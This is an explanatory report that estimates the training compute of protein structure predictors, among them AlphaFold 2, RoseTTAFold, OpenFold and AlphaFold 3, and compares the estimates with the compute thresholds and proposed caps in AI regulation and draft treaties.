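# Training compute of protein structure predictors compared with proposed limits on AI training

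## What training compute measures and how limits use it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The US government included a training compute threshold in its rules for AI developers in 2023, and the European Union did the same in 2024. Some researchers and campaigners want to go further and ban any training run above a set amount. They aim these limits at general-purpose systems, such as the models behind chatbots, and often add that specialised scientific tools would be unaffected. A common example is AlphaFold, a family of Google DeepMind programs that predict the shapes of proteins.

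### Proteins and the models that study them

Proteins speed up chemical reactions, carry signals and hold tissue together in living things. Each one is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. Cells use twenty standard kinds, so biologists can write a protein's amino-acid sequence as a string of letters, typically a few hundred letters long. The chain folds into a three-dimensional structure, which heavily influences what the protein does. An enzyme, for example, may have a pocket that fits one molecule and few others, and a drug may work by blocking that pocket.

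Reading a protein's sequence takes little effort, while finding its structure can take months of laboratory work. Researchers locate the atoms with X-ray crystallography, NMR spectroscopy or electron microscopy (RCSB PDB, *PDB Statistics*) and deposit the results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that dates from 1971. The archive passed 250,000 entries at the end of February 2026, according to RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management* (2026). The entries are experimental structures of proteins and of nucleic acids (DNA and RNA), and laboratories added more than 20,000 in 2025. They represent an enormous amount of laboratory work, but they are a small training set compared with the trillions of words developers use to train a chatbot.

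A structure predictor uses a protein's amino-acid sequence to predict the coordinates of the atoms in the folded protein, usually with a confidence score for each region. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind published in 2021, also takes in a multiple sequence alignment, which lines up the sequences of related proteins position by position. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one tends to go with a compensating change in the other, so positions that vary together across species are probably neighbours. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, extends the method to complexes in which proteins bind DNA, RNA or small molecules such as drugs. Developers train these predictors on the Protein Data Bank and often add a distillation set of structures that an existing model has predicted.

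A protein language model can learn from sequences alone. Developers train it to fill in hidden amino acids or predict the next one in a sequence, much as a text model predicts words. For each position, it outputs a probability for every possible amino acid. Other programs can also use its internal numerical description of the protein. Mutations to which the model assigns very low probabilities are more likely to damage the protein. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes how researchers used such models during the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic to predict viral fitness and escape from immunity. Sequence databases are far larger than the archive of structures, which gives developers a reason to train bigger models for longer.

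### Counting operations

One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. Over a week at that speed, it would perform 1.9 × 10^20 operations.

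No real training run keeps its chips at peak speed, because they spend time waiting for memory and for one another. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a research group that tracks AI models, puts it at around 30–50% for large runs. This gives the first way to estimate training compute:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

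OpenAI trained ImageGPT, an image model, in 2020 using roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. Epoch AI estimates the training compute at 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP by multiplying the chip-days by 86,400 seconds per day, the chip's peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 30%.

The second way counts the operations in the model itself. A model consists of parameters, numbers that training adjusts. To process one token (a word or part of a word), a standard language model does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, hence the usual shortcut:

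training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the model goes through its data more than once, each pass counts. The shortcut suits ordinary language models, including protein language models of the same design. It greatly underestimates the compute of AlphaFold-class tools, because they apply the same parameters repeatedly to every pair of positions in a protein. For these tools, one has to count operations layer by layer or estimate compute from the hardware used.

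All such figures are rough. Epoch AI treats a well-documented estimate as accurate to within a factor of three, and a speculative one to within a factor of about thirty. The total also depends on what is counted. The EU's AI Act mentions synthetic data generation and later fine-tuning as part of the total, whereas Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. For a structure predictor, this choice determines whether the total includes the compute used to produce a distillation set.

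These totals are written as powers of ten. Each step in the exponent multiplies the number by ten, so 10^25 is ten thousand times 10^21. Chip time makes the difference easier to see. NVIDIA lists its H100 chip at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. That figure relies on sparsity, a technique that skips some of the calculations. Without it, NVIDIA's datasheet gives half that speed, or about 10^15 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, the chip times are as follows.

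| Training compute | One H100 | 1,000 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^21 FLOP | 29 days | 42 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP | 8 years | 3 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 800 years | 292 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8,000 years | 8 years |

A university group using one good chip for a month can perform 10^21 operations. It would need ten thousand such chips to perform 10^25 operations in the same time.

### Why regulators count operations

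Regulators care about what a model can do and what harm could follow, but they use training compute as a proxy largely because it can be estimated before training starts. A developer planning a run knows the size of the model and of the dataset, and so can estimate the compute in advance, while most tests of capability need a trained model. Heim and Koessler add that an outside party such as a cloud provider can verify the figure without seeing the code or the data. Training compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that chips for a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million, based on rental prices they call optimistic, so a high threshold does not affect small firms and most academics. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) includes another reason for using compute as a proxy, which is that few companies make the chips, so governments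 can detect large concentrations of them and deny access.

In language models, training compute was strongly connected with capability. Researchers found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its data. Models with lower loss also tended to do better on tests. Heim and Koessler reason that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Each of these correlations is imperfect, so they call compute "a very crude proxy" and recommend it only as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

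Training compute has become a less reliable guide to a model's capability since EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act. At that time, pre-training, the initial stage of training on large amounts of text, took 90–99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, a 2025 article written jointly with members of Google DeepMind's policy team. Developers now get large gains outside pre-training. The article compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a model that probably started from it and had further training in step-by-step reasoning. The score on a set of hard science questions rose from 48% to 77%, though the additional training likely used less than a tenth of the compute of the original pre-training. The newer model also spent longer on each answer, so the extra training does not explain the whole gain. According to *Beyond Training* (2026),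 using more computation when a model runs can also reduce the training a capability requires. A capability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts. Neither work rejects training compute as a first screen.

AI companies have begun to discuss pre-training loss as another basis for limits. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on it. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which publishes the company's own loss curve and discusses the drawbacks of loss as a limit. A limit on this loss would not apply to AlphaFold, because the loss measures how well a language model compresses text, and structure predictors do not model text.

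The case for counting operations is weaker for biological models. Heim and Koessler found little research on scaling laws for specialised biological tools, among which they include AlphaFold 2. They judged that other factors, such as data quality, matter much more for these tools than for general models. They were unsure whether compute thresholds make sense for such tools, or for models trained on large amounts of biological sequence, such as the protein language model ESM3. A low operation count is therefore good evidence that a compute rule will not cover a biological model, but much weaker evidence about how capable or dangerous the model is.

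### Reporting thresholds and training caps

A reporting threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer has legal duties but may still train the model. A training cap is an amount above which the training run is forbidden. People often confuse the two because both are written as powers of ten and called "compute limits".

The best-known compute thresholds in law trigger reporting requirements. Under the 2023 US executive order on AI, since rescinded, a company planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations had to notify the government, describe how it protected the model from theft, and share the results of its safety tests. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The model's provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents,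 but may argue that the presumption is wrong in its case.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* describes its main provision as a ban on developing AI systems above a set amount of compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a similar cap. Aguirre (2025), in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the essay *Keep The Future Human*, combines a cap with a reporting requirement. Developers would report the compute of every model above 10^25 FLOP, and the hard limit would initially be 10^27 FLOP, so models between the two thresholds would be allowed but would have to be reported.

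The difference between a reporting threshold and a cap matters most when the rule covers a model it was not meant to cover. Under a reporting threshold, the developer of a harmless model files paperwork and perhaps runs some tests. Under a cap, the developer cannot build the model. Heim and Koessler argue that stricter requirements call for higher thresholds, and that compute alone should not generally determine which safety measures a developer must take, although they allow exceptions where a threshold is high enough to affect only a few rich companies. A cap bases the whole decision on compute, which is a crude proxy. This may do no harm to biology if the cap is far above anything a biologist would train, but the harm grows as the cap is lowered.

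### AlphaFold as the example

Advocates of limits on general AI have reason to mention AlphaFold, because it is among the most admired uses of AI in science and a policy that would have prevented it would be hard to defend. Aguirre (2025), in *Engineering the future*, a later chapter of the same essay, writes that some of the most capable systems are narrow ones well inside his proposed limits, and gives AlphaFold as the example, with "only 100,000th of GPT-4's FLOP number". That fraction looks too small. Estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, somewhat above 10^25 operations and AlphaFold 2 at about 3 × 10^21, so GPT-4 used several thousand times as many. His conclusion still holds at least for AlphaFold 2, which is far below a cap of 10^27 operations.

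In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) called for a ceiling on training compute that would fall as algorithms became more efficient. He said he might exempt systems trained solely on problems in biology and not on text from the internet, but would drop the exemption at once if it complicated matters. A biological model might therefore have to stay under the same ceiling as other models.

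Whether an AlphaFold-class tool would remain lawful depends on how much compute its training takes, how high the limit is now and after any later reduction, and which systems the rule covers. Definitions of coverage differ greatly. The EU's threshold applies to general-purpose models, so it excludes a program of any size that only predicts molecular structures. The 2023 executive order covered "any model" above its main threshold and set a second threshold, a thousand times lower at 10^23 operations, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. *Article II* of the If Anyone Builds It draft treaty defines artificial intelligence as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, or that takes actions in physical, social or cyber domains, and expressly includes systems that can learn from experience. On a plain reading, this definition includes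 AlphaFold, which would stay legal only if it fell below the compute limit or had a separate exemption.

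## How much computation AlphaFold 2 needed

DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold 2 reports the hardware and training time but not the number of operations. These figures imply that one training run used about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. The chips could have performed at most about 7.5 × 10^21 FLOP in that time. The whole project used more, because the team trained several models and ran experiments whose compute it did not report.

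AlphaFold 2 came close to laboratory accuracy. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports its results in CASP14, the 2020 round of a blind test in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet released. AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein backbone was 0.96 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångström), compared with 2.8 ångström for the next best method.

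### From chips and days to operations

Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 cores of TPU v3, a chip that Google designed for machine learning. Each core processed one piece of a protein, called a crop, at a time. The initial stage took about a week, and the model processed around 10 million crops, each 256 residues (amino acids in a chain) long. Fine-tuning on crops of 384 residues took about four more days.

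DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 TPU v3 cores, which is 64 chips because each chip has two cores. DeepMind's 2020 announcement, *AlphaFold*, describes the same hardware as "16 TPUv3s", counting boards of four chips. Other authors have written "128 TPUs". Reading "128 TPUs" as 128 chips would double the estimate, and reading "16 TPUv3s" as 16 chips would divide it by four.

A TPU v3 chip has a peak speed of about 1.23 × 10^14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Google's figures for the next generation agree with this. TPU v4 peaks at 275 trillion FLOP/s, and insideHPC's *Google Cloud Says TPU-Powered Machine Learning Hub Delivers 9 Exaflops Aggregate Power* (2022) puts that at about 2.2 times the speed of TPU v3, which implies 125 trillion for the older chip. The calculation is then short:

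64 chips × 1.23 × 10^14 FLOP/s = 7.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s

11 days × 86,400 seconds per day = 950,400 seconds

7.9 × 10^15 × 950,400 ≈ 7.5 × 10^21 FLOP

That figure is a maximum, which assumes the chips were never idle. The actual amount depends on their utilisation, which Jumper and colleagues do not report. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* suggests assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks. At 40%, AlphaFold 2 took 3.0 × 10^21 FLOP, the commonly quoted figure. One H100 chip at the same utilisation would need about three months to perform the same amount of computation.

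| Assumed utilisation | Initial training (7 days) | Fine-tuning (4 days) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 4.8 × 10^20 | 2.7 × 10^20 | 7.5 × 10^20 |
| 20% | 9.5 × 10^20 | 5.4 × 10^20 | 1.5 × 10^21 |
| 30% | 1.4 × 10^21 | 8.2 × 10^20 | 2.2 × 10^21 |
| 40% | 1.9 × 10^21 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 3.0 × 10^21 |
| 50% | 2.4 × 10^21 | 1.4 × 10^21 | 3.7 × 10^21 |
| 100% (ceiling) | 4.8 × 10^21 | 2.7 × 10^21 | 7.5 × 10^21 |

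Raising the assumed chip utilization from 20% to 50% multiplies the estimate by 2.5. Epoch AI's usual margin for a well-documented model, a factor of three either way, would give a range of 1 × 10^21 to 9 × 10^21 FLOP, but the top of that range is more than the chips could have performed.

The 40% utilisation figure may be too high. *ScaleFold* (Zhu, Nowaczynski and colleagues, 2024) measured where the time goes when Nvidia chips train OpenFold, an open reproduction of AlphaFold 2. Matrix multiplications and similar heavy arithmetic took only 24% of the running time. Another 65% went on steps that do little arithmetic and mostly wait for data from memory, and 9% on delays in the CPUs that issue the instructions. A single training step launched more than 150,000 separate operations, many too small to keep a large chip busy. Nearly all the arithmetic happened in that 24% of the running time,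 so overall utilisation could hardly have been above a quarter even if the chips had run every multiplication at full speed. The chips fell short of full speed in the attention layers, which took a third of the time and reached 26% of their theoretical performance.

DeepMind used different chips and software, so these percentages do not carry over directly. But the many small steps are part of the model's design and would slow a TPU too, so the true total may well be nearer 10^21 than 3 × 10^21. The higher figure is still better for testing the claim that AlphaFold is small, because an overestimate makes the test harder to pass.

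### Why the rule for language models fails

Epoch AI prefers counting operations to counting chip time, because then nobody has to guess the utilisation. Where it tried both methods on the same models, the results differed by no more than a factor of 1.7. It would be natural, then, to check the AlphaFold 2 estimate with the usual shortcut of six operations per parameter per token. The model has about 97 million parameters, by Zhu and colleagues' count. If each residue counts as a token, the initial stage comes to:

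6 × 97 million parameters × 10 million crops × 256 residues ≈ 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP

The hardware method gave 1.9 × 10^21 for the same stage, about 1,300 times as much. Even at 10% utilisation, the two estimates would differ by a factor of more than 300.

The shortcut assumes that the network uses each parameter only once per token. Epoch AI warns that the shortcut fails for networks that share parameters, such as image models that slide one small filter across a whole picture. It recommends counting connections instead, so that a parameter used in a thousand places counts a thousand times.

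AlphaFold 2 applies its parameters in a great many places. For each protein, it keeps two tables. One holds the multiple sequence alignment, with a row for each related sequence and a column for each residue. The other has an entry for every pair of residues and holds what the network has so far inferred about their relative positions. Each of the 48 blocks in a stack called the Evoformer updates both tables and passes information between them. A smaller structure module then turns the result into coordinates.

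The first reason AlphaFold 2 needed so much computation is its table of residue pairs. A crop of 256 residues has 256 × 256 = 65,536 pairs, and the network applies the same parameters to each of them. The shortcut counts only one use of each parameter per residue, so its estimate for that part of the model is too low by a factor of 256. The network also processes every row of the alignment, not just the protein of interest. With 128 sequences, it applies the same parameters to 128 × 256 = 32,768 entries, whereas a language model would use them 256 times.

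Some of the network's operations involve no parameters, so a count based on parameters misses them. Distances in space have to be consistent: if residue A is close to B, and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C. Jumper and colleagues built this constraint into the network. To update its entry for one pair of residues, the network runs through every possible third residue and combines the entries for the other two sides of the triangle. Updating every pair in a 256-residue crop takes 256^3, or about 17 million, combinations. The network describes each pair with 128 numbers, and each combination takes one multiplication and one addition per number, so one triangle update takes 2 × 128 × 256^3 ≈ 4.3 × 10^9 operations. Each of the 48 blocks contains two of these updates, which brings the total to about 1.2 × 10^12 operations per crop, including the backward pass. That is about eight times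 the 1.5 × 10^11 that the language-model shortcut gives for the entire model. Each block also contains two triangle attention steps, which compare the same triples in a different way and take more operations.

The last cause is recycling, in which AlphaFold 2 feeds its output back into its input, running the whole network up to four times for each prediction. Training adjusts the parameters only through the last pass, so the earlier passes skip the backward calculation, which takes most of the computation. Jumper and colleagues describe the extra training time as minor.

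Together, these causes easily account for a gap of several hundred, but a gap of 1,300 is harder to explain. This is another hint that the TPUs ran at less than 40% of their peak.

The computation needed also rises steeply with the length of the crop. Lengthening it from 256 residues to 384, a factor of 1.5, gives 2.25 times as many pairs and 3.4 times as many triangles. DeepMind also enlarged the alignment for fine-tuning, which helps explain why a stage meant only to refine the model took four days. Zhu and colleagues note that the attention steps in the Evoformer use memory in proportion to the cube of the length, compared with the square for an ordinary language model.

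AlphaFold 2 is therefore a small model that uses a lot of computation on each example. At 40% utilisation, it used about 1.9 × 10^14 operations per crop in the initial stage. A language model with as many parameters could train on more than 300,000 tokens with the same number of operations. An official checking a developer's declaration using only the parameter count and dataset size would get an estimate of AlphaFold 2's training compute that was hundreds of times too low.

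### One run or the whole project

The 3 × 10^21 figure covers a single 11-day run, but DeepMind needed more than one. Jumper and colleagues first trained a model on experimental structures and used it to predict the structures of 355,993 further protein sequences. They then trained the final model from scratch, taking 75% of its examples from these predictions and 25% from the Protein Data Bank. The final system consists of five such models trained from different random seeds, some with access to known structures of related proteins and some without. To make a prediction, AlphaFold runs all five and keeps the result with the highest confidence score.

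If the first model and the five final ones each took a full 11 days, the six runs used a total of 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP. This is probably an overestimate, since models can share an early stage of training. However, it excludes the computation used when the team later fine-tuned the five models again to add another confidence score.

DeepMind wrote in 2020 that it had used its 128 cores for "a few weeks", which is longer than the 11 days for one run. The two figures are consistent if DeepMind was counting two runs, one to make the labelling model and one to make a final model, which would take 22 days in total. Running 128 cores for 22 days at 40% utilisation corresponds to 6 × 10^21 FLOP.

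Making the predictions also took computation. Jumper and colleagues report that predicting the structure of a protein of 384 residues takes around one GPU-minute. At that speed, 355,993 proteins would take about 6,000 hours on one Nvidia V100 chip, or 8 × 10^20 FLOP at 30% utilisation. This is a fraction of the computation in one AlphaFold 2 training run, though later developers made far larger distillation sets.

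The compute used for experiments is harder to estimate. The paper includes a series of ablations, in which the team removed one component at a time, retrained the model and measured how much accuracy it lost. DeepMind must have run many other trials during what it called four years of work. Epoch AI recommends leaving such runs out of a model's training compute, partly because developers seldom report them. Leaving them out also makes sense for a comparison with legal thresholds, which apply to a model and not to a research programme. Including them could still raise the total considerably, since a hundred full-length experiments would have used 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a hundred times the quoted figure. The published record does not show how many experiments there were or how long they ran.

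Finally, some of the work ran on ordinary processors rather than TPUs. Every training example needs an alignment, which these processors build by searching very large sequence databases for relatives of the protein. One of the databases, which DeepMind's team assembled for the purpose, covers 2.2 billion sequences. A review, *Advances in AI for Protein Structure Prediction*, puts the processor time for alignments on the scale that training requires at millions of hours. If a processor core performs 10^11 operations per second, which is a generous assumption, a million core-hours is 3.6 × 10^20 operations, so several million could approach the computation used in the training run itself. Much of this work consists of comparing letters and looking up scores, and it is doubtful that a rule that counts the operations used to train a model would include it.

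| What the count includes | FLOP at 40% utilisation |
| --- | --- |
| One final model | 3 × 10^21 |
| One final model, the labelling model and its predictions | 7 × 10^21 |
| Labelling model and all five final models, each a full run | 1.8 × 10^22 |

The choice of what to count changes the total by a factor of six, more than any reasonable disagreement about utilisation would. All three totals are below 10^23 FLOP, but the last is within a factor of six of it.

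### RoseTTAFold and the retrainings of AlphaFold 2

RoseTTAFold, a 2021 model from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, helps to show whether AlphaFold 2's training compute was typical. Like AlphaFold 2, it processes sequences, pairs of residues and three-dimensional positions together. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 130-million-parameter model took four weeks to train on eight V100 chips. The paper estimates that training used at most 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP and cost about $10,000 at 2023 cloud prices.

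The "at most" is not quite right, because Moulange and colleagues assumed a high utilisation of 62% but their total implies a peak speed of only about 31 trillion FLOP/s. That is the V100's speed for 16-bit arithmetic without its tensor cores, the circuits specialised for matrix multiplication. With tensor cores the peak is 125 trillion FLOP/s, and the same utilisation gives a total of 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP. A more ordinary 30% utilisation would give 7 × 10^20. RoseTTAFold therefore probably took several times less compute than AlphaFold 2, but not necessarily eight times less. Moulange and colleagues also place RoseTTAFold three orders of magnitude below the 10^23 threshold in the US executive order, but their own estimate is lower than the threshold by a factor of 270, and the corrected one by a factor of about 70.

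OpenFold is a closer comparison, because its developers set out to repeat AlphaFold 2's training and publish everything needed to do it again. *OpenProteinSet* describes a run on 44 of Nvidia's A100 chips, with a distillation set of 270,000 proteins. On 90 protein domains from the next round of CASP, OpenFold scored an average of 73.8 out of 100 and AlphaFold 2 scored 74.6, a difference well within the margin of error. Training a separate model to label the distillation set would have cost too much, so the team used DeepMind's published parameters to make the predictions. A count of only OpenFold's own training therefore leaves out the DeepMind run that produced those parameters.

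Weights & Biases' *OpenFold* reports that OpenFold's training took around 100,000 A100-hours. At 40% utilisation that would be 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP, fifteen times the estimate for AlphaFold 2, for what should be much the same work. Lower utilisation explains part of the difference. Zhu and colleagues quote a speed for OpenFold of 6.19 seconds per step, with 128 crops in each step. If one A100 handles each crop, it could perform 1.9 × 10^15 operations in that time at full speed. AlphaFold 2's TPUs could perform at most 4.8 × 10^14 operations per crop. So the A100s were running at a quarter of their peak at most, and at about a tenth if the TPUs reached 40%. At a tenth, 100,000 hours comes to 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP. This is still more than one AlphaFold 2 run, and the total probably includes repeated or experimental runs, since 10 million crops at 6.19 seconds per step take only about 17,000 A100-hours.

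The length of a training run is a poor indicator of its compute. In the ScaleFold project, Zhu and colleagues at Nvidia cut AlphaFold 2's initial training from seven days to ten hours, a factor of about 17. They used 2,080 H100 chips, whose combined peak speed is about 260 times that of DeepMind's 64 TPUs.

| Training run (initial stage only) | Chips | Time | Chip-hours | Ceiling in FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
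| AlphaFold 2, Jumper and colleagues | 64 TPU v3 | 7 days | 10,800 | 4.8 × 10^21 |
| ScaleFold, smaller cluster | 1,056 H100 | 12.4 hours | 13,100 | 4.7 × 10^22 |
| ScaleFold, larger cluster | 2,080 H100 | 10 hours | 20,800 | 7.4 × 10^22 |

The time for the smaller cluster comes from NVIDIA. Doubling the number of chips saved less than two and a half hours and used nearly 60% more chip time. The extra chips helped so little because AlphaFold's training fails to converge if a step contains more than 256 crops. Beyond 256 chips, the only way to use more hardware is to split each crop between several chips, which then spend much of their time waiting for one another. On H100s, a step of 128 crops took 1.80 seconds with one chip per crop. With eight chips per crop it took 0.65 seconds, which was almost three times faster but used almost three times as much chip time.

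The number of operations did not fall in proportion to the training time, and may have risen. The batch sizes and the 50,000 to 60,000 steps that Zhu and colleagues report imply that the model processed about 12 to 15 million crops, compared with around 10 million in the original. Even if each crop took the most computation the TPUs could have done per crop, the total would be at most 7 × 10^21 FLOP, under a tenth of what the larger H100 cluster could have done in ten hours. The standard assumption of 40% utilisation would give 3 × 10^22 FLOP and overstate the compute at least fourfold. The accuracy of the hardware method depends on the assumed utilisation, and the usual assumption can be badly wrong for AlphaFold-class tools on large modern clusters.

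Most of ScaleFold's changes reduced the time chips spent idle by merging small operations into larger ones and preparing data so that one slow example no longer held up the rest. One change also reduced the amount of arithmetic, perhaps by a quarter. To save memory, OpenFold discards intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculates them during the backward pass. ScaleFold spread each crop over eight chips, which left enough memory to keep those results. ScaleFold also reports a time of 7.51 minutes, but this is for a benchmark that starts from a partly trained model and stops at a lower accuracy, so it can't be used to estimate the computation needed to train from scratch.

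A developer who accepts a slightly worse model can save far more compute by stopping early. Weights & Biases reports that OpenFold reached 90% of its final accuracy in the first 3,000 of its 100,000 A100-hours of training. At a tenth of peak speed, that is about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a tenth of the estimate for AlphaFold 2.

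## How much computation AlphaFold 3 and its open reproductions needed

DeepMind's main paper on AlphaFold 3 reports neither the chips nor the training time. The usual estimate of its training compute is about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, about fourteen times as much as AlphaFold 2. The chips used for OpenFold3-preview2, the best-documented open reproduction, could have performed at most 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP during training. At typical utilisation the total would be just under 10^23 FLOP, but a count of the operations suggests it was nearer 10^22. Predicting the structures in its distillation set took roughly as much computation as the training run.

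### What changed in the design

AlphaFold 3 handles more than proteins, so it divides its inputs into units called tokens. A token is one amino acid, one building block of DNA or RNA, or one atom of anything else. A drug with 35 atoms therefore takes up as many tokens as a stretch of protein 35 amino acids long.

AlphaFold 3 does much less computation on the multiple sequence alignment than AlphaFold 2, which updated the alignment in all 48 of its Evoformer blocks. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller stage of four blocks, which replaces full attention with a weighted average that needs less computation. The model then drops the alignment. The next 48 blocks, called the Pairformer, work on the table of token pairs and on a list with one entry per token. They still run AlphaFold 2's triangle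 updates and triangle attention, which remain the steps whose computation grows fastest, with the cube of the crop length.

A diffusion module now produces the atom positions. During training, DeepMind adds random noise to the true coordinates, and the module learns to recover them. To make a prediction, the module starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. Running the module once takes far less computation than running the Pairformer, so for each Pairformer pass DeepMind trains the module on 48 copies of the structure, each with its own random rotation, shift and noise. With 256 crops in a training step, the module processes 12,288 noisy structures per step. Training also runs a shortened version of the whole generation process, because the part of the network that predicts confidence needs a finished structure as input.

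DeepMind trained AlphaFold 3 first on crops of 384 tokens, then fine-tuned it on crops of 640 and 768. Abramson and colleagues found that the larger crops improved every accuracy measure, especially those for the places where two proteins touch. But larger crops take far more computation and memory. In *MegaFold*, La, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found that doubling the length from 96 to 192 tokens in an open implementation of the model made the intermediate results of the attention steps take up 6.6 times as much memory.

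### The estimate for AlphaFold 3

Estimates usually assume that DeepMind used 256 Nvidia A100 chips for about 20 days. Since the main paper does not give these numbers, the result is less secure than the one for AlphaFold 2. At the A100's peak speed, the ceiling is:

256 chips × 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 20 days × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP

At 30% utilisation the run would have used 4.1 × 10^22 FLOP.

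The published training curves make the assumed hardware plausible. Abramson and colleagues report that accuracy on protein–protein interfaces took more than 60,000 steps to reach 97% of its peak in the initial stage. OpenFold3-preview2, which follows much the same recipe, averaged 7.8 seconds per step on 256 of the newer H100 chips. If A100s took twice as long per step, 20 days would allow about 110,000 steps, enough for the initial stage and some fine-tuning, but two or three days would be too short.

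La and colleagues give a different figure for AlphaFold 3's training time, 11 days on 128 GPUs, but they cite *FastFold* (2022), a paper about AlphaFold 2 that came out two years before AlphaFold 3.

DeepMind also trained more than one version of AlphaFold 3. It tested the model on 428 structures of proteins bound to small molecules. Some of these were older than the model's normal training data cut-off, so DeepMind trained a separate model with an earlier cut-off to keep the test fair. It trained another version that takes information about the pocket where the molecule binds as input. Three full training runs would take 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP at 30% utilisation, though DeepMind may have made the pocket version with less compute by fine-tuning an existing model.

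### OpenFold3-preview2

OpenFold3-preview2 comes from Mohammed AlQuraishi's laboratory at Columbia University and its partners in the OpenFold consortium. The OpenFold3 Team's *OpenFold3-preview2 Technical Report* gives the hardware as 256 H100 chips and the length as 155,000 training steps, but not the time taken. Pandit, Koodli and colleagues (2026), in *STORM*, a paper on predicting how tightly drugs bind, put it at 14 days. That makes 86,016 chip-hours. The examples in OpenFold's training guide use 16-bit arithmetic, for which an H100 peaks at 989 trillion FLOP/s:

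86,016 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s ≈ 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP

| Assumed utilisation | AlphaFold 3 (256 A100s for 20 days, unconfirmed) | OpenFold3-preview2 (256 H100s for 14 days) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10^22 | 3.1 × 10^22 |
| 20% | 2.8 × 10^22 | 6.1 × 10^22 |
| 30% | 4.1 × 10^22 | 9.2 × 10^22 |
| 40% | 5.5 × 10^22 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| 50% | 6.9 × 10^22 | 1.5 × 10^23 |
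| 100% (ceiling) | 1.4 × 10^23 | 3.1 × 10^23 |

Training OpenFold3-preview2 took more than 10^23 FLOP if utilisation was above about 33%. Estimates usually assume 30% or 40%, so the hardware method cannot show whether training exceeded 10^23 FLOP without better evidence of the actual utilisation.

The choice of peak speed matters just as much. Nvidia's headline figure of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, which assumes sparsity, raises the ceiling to 6.1 × 10^23 and the estimate at 30% of peak to 1.8 × 10^23, well above 10^23. Pandit and colleagues use this doubled speed only to convert H100-hours into hours on Nvidia's smaller L4 chip. Their L4 speed is doubled in the same way, so the error cancels in the conversion, but it would remain in a total calculated by multiplying the chip-hours by 1,979 trillion.

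La and colleagues' measurements suggest that utilisation was low. A training step in the open implementation they studied launched about 36,000 separate linear-layer operations, more than a hundred times as many as a language model of similar size. As in AlphaFold 2, many were too small to keep the chip busy. Loading and preparing data took 38% of the time, often leaving the chip idle. OpenFold prepares much of its data in advance, so it probably lost less time to this.

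They also measured utilisation directly at several model sizes. With 1.06 billion parameters, the ordinary software reached 19.9% and their improved version 25.2%. With 1.81 billion, the ordinary software ran out of memory and the improved version reached 44.9%. Smaller models had lower utilisation because fixed overheads took up more of the time. OpenFold3 has only 368 million parameters, according to NVIDIA's *openfold3* (2026), so 20% is a generous assumption for it. At 20%, its training used 6.1 × 10^22 FLOP. These percentages leave out operations that the chip repeats to save memory. Counting them could raise the total by up to a third, but it would still be below 10^23.

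### Counting the operations

The published design also allows a rough count that does not depend on utilisation. Each Pairformer block applies about 560,000 parameters to every pair of tokens, at two operations each. Its triangle steps take another 1,536 operations for every triple of tokens. A crop of 384 tokens has 147,456 pairs and 57 million triples, so one block needs:

147,456 × 1.1 million + 57 million × 1,536 ≈ 2.5 × 10^11 operations

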